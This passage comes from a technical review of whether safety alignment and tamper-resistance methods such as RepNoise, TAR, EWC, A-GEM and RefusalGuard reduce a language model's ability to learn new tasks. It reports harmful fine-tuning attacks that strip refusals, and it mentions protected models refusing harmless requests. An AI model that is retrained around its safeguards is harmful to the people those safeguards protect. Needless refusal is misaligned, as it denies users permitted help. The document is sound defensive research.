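On average, the base models improved by 16 percent and the instruction-tuned models got about 1 percent worse. Measured in points, however, the instruction-tuned models gained more, an average of 0.18 compared with 0.12. The 0.18 average depends almost entirely on Llama-3-8B, so it isn't good evidence that instruction-tuned models are more plastic either. But it does mean that which group looks more plastic depends on whether improvement is measured in percentages or points.

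Sivapiran and Uddin say that Qwen's instruction-tuned version clearly shows the trade-off, because its score barely moved from 7.59. But a model that already writes good code may have had little to learn from this data. Their sentence summarising the trade-off also gives both groups the same average improvement, 42.3 percent, presumably by mistake.

Their results on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, are better evidence for their view. The base version of Llama-3-8B rose from 63.0 to 69.0 percent after DPO, while the instruction-tuned version fell from 64.6 to 63.0. CodeLlama's base version rose from 55.6 to 60.8 percent, while its instruction-tuned version fell from 54.8 to 53.7. The two versions of each model began within two points of each other, so the starting scores can't explain why the base versions finished 6 and 7 points ahead.

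These are only two of the five pairs, and the instruction-tuned versions finished ahead in the other three. With 378 problems, the margin of error on each gap is about 7 points. The lower scores may also come from forgetting. The instruction-tuned versions in these two pairs ended below where they began, which suggests that the new training damaged coding skills they already had. Reduced plasticity could have contributed, but the study can't separate it from forgetting or show how much of either effect came from safety training.

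### Learning from questions before documents

Earlier training can help when it prepares a model for later training. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) set out to teach Llama-2 facts from Wikipedia articles about 2023, which were largely new to it. The usual method was to train on the documents first and on questions and answers afterwards. They reversed the order so that the model would learn how people ask for facts before training on the documents.

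The test used 256 held-back articles about films, and the models were trained on these articles without the accompanying questions. Another 1,720 film articles supplied practice documents and questions. The table gives the exact-match scores, in percent, on questions about the 256 test films.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Test documents only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
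| Practice and test documents, then practice questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| All documents and practice questions mixed together | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Practice questions, then test documents | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| Practice questions, then the same questions mixed with their documents, then test documents | 45.4 | 62.7 |

The last method beat the usual one by about 15 points in the smaller model and 16 in the larger, but much of that gain depended on combining the practice questions with the documents that answered them. Training on the practice questions alone before the test documents, instead of on the test documents only, added 1.0 point for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.0 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. The articles had about five questions each, so the test probably contained around 1,260 questions. That gives a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so only the larger gain is convincing.

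The experiment does not show that refusal training also helps a model learn facts, because it included no refusal training. The practice questions were about films, had short answers and looked like the test questions. Jiang and colleagues reduced one advantage of this by adding 64 question-and-answer pairs to the documents-only training, because the model otherwise struggled to keep to the format. The practice questions still taught the model to connect a question with a fact, whereas a refusal teaches it to connect a question with declining to answer and provides no fact to look for. Refusal training could leave the learning of facts unchanged, or even make it harder.

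The word "instruction-tuned" in the title makes the finding sound broader than it is, because the paper uses it to mean training on questions and answers, which covers much less than a commercial chat model's instruction tuning. The result does show that an extra round of training does not always reduce plasticity. The content of the training can matter more than whether it took place.

### Learning a task after safety training

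In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) at Meta trained the Llama-2-7B base model on a safety task and then on a question-answering task, or in the opposite order. Each stage lasted 100 steps, with 2,261 examples per dataset, and they averaged the results over three seeds.

The question-answering tasks were the ARC science questions and two tests of common sense, CQA and CQA2. The three safety tasks were ToxiGen, in which the model decided whether a statement was toxic; BBQ, in which it answered questions designed to reveal social bias; and SaFeRDialogues, in which it learned to respond gracefully when someone objected to an unsafe remark.

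Plasticity can be measured by comparing a model's accuracy immediately after learning a task from the base model with its accuracy after learning the same task from a safety-trained one. Comparing the final scores from the two training orders would not measure this, because later training can erase some of what the model learned. When the model learned CQA first and BBQ second, training on BBQ lowered its CQA accuracy to 53.4 percent. Adding back the reported forgetting gives its accuracy immediately after learning CQA, which is 53.4 + 16.87 = 70.27 percent.

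| Task learned | Directly from base | After ToxiGen | After BBQ | After SaFeRDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 77.21% | 75.15% | 77.64% | 75.95% |
| CQA | 70.27% | 72.81% | 71.32% | 70.02% |
| CQA2 | 61.08% | 60.60% | 59.43% | 60.17% |

Across the nine pairs, accuracy was 0.3 points lower on average after safety training, with individual differences ranging from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 2.5. These figures could slightly exaggerate the loss. The researchers started the second stage from the best first-stage model, and if they also used that model to calculate forgetting, the "directly from base" scores come from a favourable run.

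SaFeRDialogues is the closest of the three to safety alignment because it trains the model to give better responses, while the other two mainly test its judgement. All three scores were lower after the model was trained on it, by an average of 0.8 points. This pattern is worth checking again, but three differences would all point the same way by chance one time in four.

The results also provide little evidence that sharp regions of the loss landscape make later learning harder. Training on ToxiGen and BBQ left the model in sharper regions than training on SaFeRDialogues, but its average accuracy on the later tasks barely changed in either case.

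The experiment still lacks a neutral control, and the first stage could have helped in ways unrelated to safety. Like the later tasks, ToxiGen and BBQ used a question-and-answer format, so practice with it may have hidden a small loss of plasticity. None of the three tasks primarily trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Ung and colleagues avoided Meta's chat model because its refusals could have interfered with the measurements.

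### What the comparisons say together

The studies differ so much in how well they isolate safety that counting results for and against a plasticity cost would be misleading.

| Study | What differed between the models | How well it isolates safety | Main confound that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* | Amount of safety data in the instruction mix | Fairly well | Models with more safety data trained for more steps |
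| Ung and colleagues | Whether a short safety task came first | Partly | No neutral task of the same length |
| Sivapiran and Uddin | Base or instruction-tuned version | Poorly | Different coding skills at the start |
| *Intern-S1* | Base or instruction-tuned version | Poorly | Coding skills learned in post-training |
| Amirizaniani and colleagues | Base or instruction-tuned version | Poorly | Practice at following a required layout |
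| Li and colleagues | Base or instruction-tuned version | Poorly | Earlier practice in mathematics |
| Jiang and colleagues | Whether practice questions came before documents | Not at all | No safety training, and practice resembled the test |

The first two studies in the table show no clear loss of learning ability. In one, models with the full safety set scored higher on SAMSum, usually by one or two points. In the other, accuracy after a safety task was a fraction of a point lower on average. Neither result is precise enough to rule out a loss of one or two points, but a ten-point loss on these tasks would have been easy to detect.

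Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models give mixed results. The largest apparent losses are around 6 or 7 points, on MBPP, while in other cases instruction tuning seems to help. Because these models differ in far more than safety, the figures don't isolate the effect of safety alignment.

A temporary slowdown in learning would be easier to miss. The SAMSum scores were measured after about 750 training steps, by which time a slower model could have caught up. Ung and colleagues trained for only 100 steps, less than one full pass through the data, so their runs were more likely to reveal slow learning. But their tasks were multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, on which a model can improve by learning how to answer without learning any new facts.

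## What protecting the safety training costs in later learning

The models compared so far had ordinary safety training, which later fine-tuning can weaken. Researchers have developed two ways to protect it. One changes a model before release so that it is hard to retrain for harmful uses. The other restricts how a model can change during later training. Both are designed to limit what training can do, so there is more reason to expect them to hinder harmless learning than there is with ordinary safety training.

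Measuring how much protecting the safety training hinders later learning requires a different control, an unprotected copy of the same safety-tuned model. The experimenter gives both models the same harmless training and compares how well they learn. Any gap is in addition to the loss of plasticity from safety alignment, which both models share.

Studies of these protections usually report fine-tuning accuracy, which some papers call utility. This is the model's score on a new task after training on it. The score doesn't show how well the model did before training or how quickly it learned.

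### Making a model hard to retrain for harm

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, introduced a method called RepNoise. It trains the model with a loss that has three parts:

RepNoise loss = loss on harmless text + α × distance between harmful activations and noise − β × loss on harmful text

The first part keeps the model good at ordinary text. The middle part pushes the activations that harmful text produces inside the model towards random noise, which leaves less information for later training to use. The last part has a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting harmful text. The constants α and β set the balance between the parts.

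To test whether the protected model could still learn harmless tasks, the researchers trained Llama-2-7b-chat and a copy protected with RepNoise for one epoch on each of five tasks from GEM, the text-generation collection described earlier. The table gives both models' ROUGE-1 scores.

| Task | Unprotected before | Unprotected after | RepNoise before | RepNoise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
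| E2E | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| DART | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| CACAPO | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Conversational weather | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

This is a properly matched test of the protection. Both models started low, improved a lot and finished within 0.01 of each other, which is good evidence that RepNoise caused no large lasting loss on tasks like these. The scores come only from the end of training, so they don't show whether the protected model learned more slowly. ROUGE-1 can also miss errors in the records. The tasks are also far from the harmful questions used to build the protection. It seems more likely to impair learning on harmless material that resembles the harmful kind, such as medical or security questions.

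Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, took a different approach with TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. During TAR training, a program repeatedly simulates someone retraining the model for harm. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same retraining would achieve less:

TAR loss = λ₁ × average loss after simulated harmful retraining + λ₂ × loss on ordinary material

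When the aim is to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model, the first part is lowest if the model's predictions on hazardous text are still as uncertain as possible after retraining. The second part penalises the model for predicting ordinary text less well or processing it differently internally. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two parts.

The researchers then fine-tuned two protected Llama-3-8B models on economics texts for two epochs. TAR-Bio, which resists learning hazardous biology, improved from 59.7 to 64.7 percent accuracy on high-school economics questions. A similar model that resists learning hazardous chemistry improved from 58.6 to 62.8 percent. Their scores on questions about the hazardous subjects stayed close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

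These gains show that the protected models could still learn something harmless, but the comparison doesn't include an unprotected model given the same economics training. If an unprotected model had also gained 5 points, TAR would have had no measurable effect on the gain. If it had gained 12, TAR would have reduced the gain by 7 points.

Part of the gain may be recovered knowledge rather than new learning. Adding the biology protection cut the model's accuracy on general exam questions outside the restricted subject from 67.3 to 54.7 percent. If the protection also damaged the model's knowledge of economics, the later training may have restored some of it.

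In both experiments on knowledge, the protection blocks knowledge of a subject rather than preserving refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues also built a version that protects refusals. It scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, a 10-point test of conversation, compared with 8.1 for the original model. Like an alignment tax, this loss came before any later training.

The RepNoise and TAR results are from 2024 and cover early versions of these protections, tested on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which are now old.

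#### Making the loss badly conditioned

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, based a protection on the curvature problem described earlier, in which one steep direction slows learning in all the others. The condition number, κ, is the highest curvature divided by the lowest. For a suitably simple loss, gradient descent with a fixed step size satisfies:

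remaining squared distance ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^steps × initial squared distance

The formula guarantees that the squared distance from the best weights will fall to 1 percent of its initial value within 44 steps when κ = 10, and within about 4,600 steps when κ = 1,000.

The method assumes that a later user freezes most of the network and trains only a new final layer. It adjusts the frozen part in advance so that κ is high for the harmful task and low for the task the model was originally trained on.

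The researchers tested it on linear models and image classifiers. In one experiment, recognising types of car stood in for the harmful task, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the original task. For a vision transformer, κ rose about eightfold on the cars and fell by about two-thirds on ImageNet. The transformer's accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 81.8 to 82.8 percent, while the accuracy of ResNet18, an older type of network, fell from 68.2 to 62.4 percent.

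ImageNet was also the only harmless task in that experiment, so the result shows that a familiar task stayed easy but doesn't show whether the model could learn an unfamiliar one. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* uses a more relevant measure, accuracy on harmless tasks after fine-tuning.

In the linear case, this kind of protection can't be selective if the data for the harmful and harmless tasks vary along the same main directions, in the same order of importance. κ for each task depends on how the frozen features line up with those directions, so no choice of features can make one task hard and the other easy. Language models are far more complicated, but the same difficulty could arise when harmful and harmless subjects share most of their vocabulary and background knowledge.

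### Restricting updates while the model learns

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers controls the training, so it can protect safety at that stage. It can borrow methods from continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without losing old ones, by treating safety as the old task.

Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from the safety-tuned weights. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the penalty is larger for weights that matter more to safety:

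total loss = task loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (new weightᵢ − safety-tuned weightᵢ)²

Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the safety behaviour is to weight i, and λ sets the overall strength. Suppose a model can learn a task perfectly by moving one weight by 3 and another by 4, and the task loss is half the squared distance remaining. The loss starts at ½ × (3² + 4²) = 12.5. If only the first weight matters for safety and λF is 2 for that weight, the best compromise moves it by 1 instead of 3, and the task loss can't fall below 2. If the penalty is so strong that the first weight can't move at all, the loss can't fall below 4.5. More training won't help, because the penalty has changed the best available solution. But if the task had needed only the second weight, even the strongest penalty wouldn't have raised the lowest achievable task loss.

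Learning without Forgetting (LwF) is a gentler form of regularisation. It lets the weights move but penalises changes in the model's final internal activations on the new task's data.

Replay mixes stored safety examples into the new training. Dark Experience Replay (DER) also stores the scores that the safety-tuned model gave to each possible next token, and penalises the new model when its scores differ. These stored scores preserve more information than the text of a refusal alone.

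Gradient projection changes the direction of an update. A-GEM, from the 2018 paper that introduced the Learning Curve Area, compares the gradient for the new task with the gradient for stored safety examples. If following the task gradient would raise the safety loss, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

new gradient = g_task − [(g_task · g_safety) ÷ ‖g_safety‖²] × g_safety

In the two-weight example, the task gradient at the start is (−3, −4), because training moves against the gradient. If increasing the first weight makes safety worse, the safety gradient might be (1, 0). The formula then gives (0, −4), so only the second weight moves. The task loss initially falls 64 percent (16/25) as fast as it would without the projection. If the two gradients don't conflict, A-GEM doesn't change the update. The guarantee that safety won't get worse holds only for very small steps.

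### What the protections cost on three tasks

*Unforgotten Safety* compared these methods with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers first aligned the Llama-2-7B base model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then trained it on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), sentiment classification (SST2) or Python programming. Each cell in the table gives the score on the new task, followed by the percentage of harmful requests the model fulfilled after that training.

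| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8 / 66.0 | 95.4 / 6.2 | 20.7 / 46.4 |
| EWC | 23.8 / 44.8 | 92.2 / 1.6 | 8.5 / 8.7 |
| LwF | 20.4 / 2.7 | 94.5 / 2.1 | 18.9 / 4.3 |
| DER | 22.0 / 0.5 | 94.4 / 0.7 | 18.9 / 0.5 |
| Refresh Learning | 22.0 / 0.2 | 87.3 / 0.2 | 20.1 / 0.0 |
| A-GEM | 22.6 / 0.9 | 95.4 / 1.6 | 20.7 / 0.4 |

Refresh Learning is a form of replay that deliberately makes the model forget a little before each update. The paper also tested merging two sets of weights after training, which scored 14.6 on programming.

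The clearest loss was on programming, where EWC scored less than half as much as ordinary fine-tuning. A-GEM matched ordinary fine-tuning on two tasks and kept the model much safer on all three, so protecting the safety training doesn't always measurably reduce later learning. On mathematics, DER lost 2.8 points and A-GEM lost 2.2, although the paper describes their losses as less than 2 points on every task.

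Those differences could easily be chance. The mathematics test had 500 problems, so the gap between two scores near 23 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points. All the protected models scored lower than the unprotected one on mathematics, but these comparisons aren't independent, because they all used the same unprotected model and the same problems. The study also used the same learning rate throughout. A method that adds a penalty may need a different rate, so tuning each method separately could shrink some of the gaps.

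The effect on later learning also depends on the model. In another mathematics test, LwF scored 13.2 points below ordinary fine-tuning on Mistral-7B, but only 2.2 points below it on Gemma-2B. DER scored 1.6 points below ordinary fine-tuning on Mistral-7B and 2.2 points above it on Gemma-2B.

Even the unprotected model had already been through safety alignment, so these results measure how much restricting the later training reduced learning. They do not show whether the alignment itself had made the model less able to learn.

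#### Why sentiment classification is a weak test

In SST2, a model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Random guessing scores about 50 percent. A pretrained model's training data already contained plenty of praise and complaint, so it may only need to learn which label to print. Such a task can be useful for checking that training works at all, but it makes a loss of plasticity hard to detect.

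The EWC results show that testing only on sentiment classification can be misleading. EWC lost 3.2 points out of 95.4 on sentiment, which looks like a small loss in exchange for better safety, but it lost 12.2 points out of 20.7 on programming.

The other two tasks are harder, but they don't isolate new learning either. Fine-tuning on mathematics or programming can bring out skills from pretraining as well as teach new ones, and the table has no scores from before the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on invented facts and formats would separate new learning from skills the model already had.

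### What RefusalGuard shows about strong preservation

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tried to restrict only the changes that matter for refusals. Their method finds a small set of directions in the model's activations that are linked to refusing. It then freezes the original weights and trains small edits to the activations. The loss penalises the part of each edit that lies along the refusal directions:

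total loss = task loss + λ × squared size of the edit along the refusal directions

The edits can move freely in every other direction. In principle, this should interfere less with learning than holding the whole model still.

In the main safety test, a stress test with ten harmful training examples, Llama-3.1-8B trained with LoRA fulfilled about 70 percent of the harmful requests on one benchmark, while the version trained with RefusalGuard fulfilled less than 1 percent. But the RefusalGuard models were less accurate on three general benchmarks. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.4 percent with RefusalGuard and 70.5 percent with LoRA, and Llama scored 67.0 percent with RefusalGuard and 76.0 percent with LoRA. The gaps on the other two benchmarks were between 6 and 7 points.

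Asif and Amiri attribute the loss to restricting updates along the refusal directions. This explanation fits the two-weight example, in which a stronger penalty leaves more of the task unlearned whenever the task needs the restricted direction. However, these scores don't directly test it. The models had trained on ten harmful examples, not on the benchmark tasks, so the scores mostly measure which existing abilities survived. The two methods also differ in more than the penalty, because LoRA trains added weight matrices and RefusalGuard trains edits to activations. Setting λ to zero while keeping everything else the same would isolate the effect of the penalty.

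On GSM8K, exact match is higher than accuracy for every method, even though an answer that exactly matches the reference should also count as correct. The two scores may come from different ways of extracting the answer, so small differences between them deserve little weight.

Asif and Amiri's separate runs on harmless mathematics, medical questions and general instructions are the better place to look for impaired learning. To test plasticity, an experimenter could run this kind of training at several values of λ and plot a learning curve for each. If stronger preservation impairs learning, the curves should fall as λ rises.

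### A theoretical limit on the loss

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways of preserving safety during fine-tuning. One adds a penalty for doing badly on a set of safety examples, much as replay does. The other keeps the new weights within a fixed distance of the safety-tuned ones.

For the first method, they prove a limit on how far the model can fall short of the best possible loss on the new task:

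shortfall ≤ λ × Σ (share of safety data with input x) × (disagreement between the safety answer and the task answer to x)

The sum covers only inputs that could appear in both the safety data and the task data. Disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose 5 percent of the safety data is questions about dangerous doses of medicines, and a hospital wants the model to answer such questions. If these questions are refused 90 percent of the time in the safety data and 10 percent of the time in the hospital's data, the disagreement is about 1.76. With λ = 0.5, the shortfall is at most 0.5 × 0.05 × 1.76, or about 0.04. If the hospital's questions never appeared in the safety data, the maximum shortfall would be zero.

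The proof assumes that the log probabilities have a fixed bound, that the model can represent the ideal answers to both kinds of data, and that training finds the best solution to the combined problem. Real training may stop well short of that solution, and the theorem doesn't cover how many steps are needed to reach it. A model could therefore learn much more slowly under the penalty even when the limit on its final shortfall is zero.

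For the second method, the proof assumes that the losses change smoothly near the safety-tuned weights. The safety loss can then increase by at most the permitted distance multiplied by its sensitivity to changes in the weights. How much the model can improve on the new task depends on the size of the task's gradient and on the curvature, and the permitted distance must be large enough to allow that improvement.

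These results set upper limits on how much safety can reduce learning, but they don't prove that it always must. The actual loss may be much smaller, for example when two objectives share the same questions and agree on every answer.

In experiments with Llama-2-7B, Chen and colleagues got results that fit the theory. Training on code conflicted less with the alignment data than training on general instructions did, presumably because the code inputs were less similar to that data. Keeping the weights close to their starting values limited learning more than adding a penalty on the alignment data did. But the data they used for alignment were general instructions with answers from GPT-4, not refusals, so the experiments test the mathematics of preserving earlier training and don't measure how much preserving safety limits later learning.

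### Preserving old abilities during alignment

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, by Sun and colleagues, uses orthogonal gradient projection to protect a model's older abilities while it learns safety, rather than to protect safety during later learning. The method removes the part of the safety update that points along directions important to those abilities. For example, if the update is (3, 4) and the first direction is important for general ability, the projected update is (0, 4).

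This can reduce the alignment tax, but it doesn't test future learning. The earlier model with weights a and b shows why. Its output depends only on the product ab, so the weights can move in many small steps from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) without changing the output. Each step is at right angles to the gradient of the output, so projection designed to preserve the outputs would allow all of these steps. The model loses none of its abilities, but it ends up responding about fifty times as strongly to the same training example.

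Projection could still help plasticity by keeping the overall change small, or it could push the safety update into directions that later learning needs. An experimenter could test this by aligning one copy of the starting checkpoint with projection and another without it, then teaching both the same new facts and formats. The experimenter would also need to check the projected model's refusals, because it may have learned less from the safety training.

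### Why safety and learning scores belong together

In *Unforgotten Safety*, ordinary fine-tuning scored slightly higher than A-GEM in mathematics, though the difference may be due to chance. Someone who saw only those scores would choose ordinary fine-tuning and miss that the model it produced fulfilled 66 percent of harmful requests.

The same problem can affect a test of plasticity cost. Suppose the safety-tuned model in the earlier example learns 31 percent of the new facts by step 100, 60 percent by step 200 and 86 percent by step 400, while the share of harmful requests it answers unsafely rises from 2 percent to 30 percent and then 65 percent. A developer who accepts no more than 5 percent unsafe answers would have to stop at step 100, with 31 percent of the facts learned. The final score of 86 percent shows that the model can learn the facts, but not that it can learn that many while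 staying within the developer's safety limit.

The experimenter should test refusals at every point on the learning curve and report two results. The learning score regardless of safety measures plasticity, and the best learning score while safety stays above a limit set in advance is closer to what a developer can use.

A low rate of unsafe answers isn't enough either, because a model that refuses everything would have a perfect safety score. In a separate comparison, where a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, models trained with DER refused 9 to 16 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful. LwF models refused no more than 3 percent, and ordinarily fine-tuned models about 1 percent. If a protection method preserves refusals by making the model refuse harmless questions too, the model could get lower exact-match scores on new material even if it has learned it.

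### Is resistance to training a cost or the purpose?

Resistance to further training is the goal for people who want to stop harmful retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when TAR blocked harmful retraining, the model did badly on ordinary questions afterwards. They consider this acceptable because the attacker is left with the damaged model. A developer releasing weights that could help someone build a weapon might reasonably accept even a model that nobody can fine-tune for any purpose.

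The same resistance also hinders people with legitimate uses. Rosati and colleagues argue that a defence is less useful if it blocks harmless training, since weights are released partly so that others can adapt them. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users would have to keep restricted material out of their data or risk a badly performing model. A university training a model on microbiology notes might not know which passages are too close to the restricted subject.

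The disagreement depends partly on how selective a protection can be. A protection that blocks only harmful learning would satisfy both sides. The GEM results suggest that this is possible when the harmless tasks are very different from the harmful ones, but the condition-number analysis and the theory of overlapping data both suggest that it gets harder as the two become more alike. A test of a protection should therefore include harmless material ranging from unrelated to closely related to the restricted subject, such as cookery, general biology and hospital microbiology.

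The burden also depends on who needs to do the training. A developer that keeps a private, unprotected copy can correct that copy and apply the protection again before the next release. A hospital or university that downloaded the protected weights has no such copy, so it bears most of the burden.
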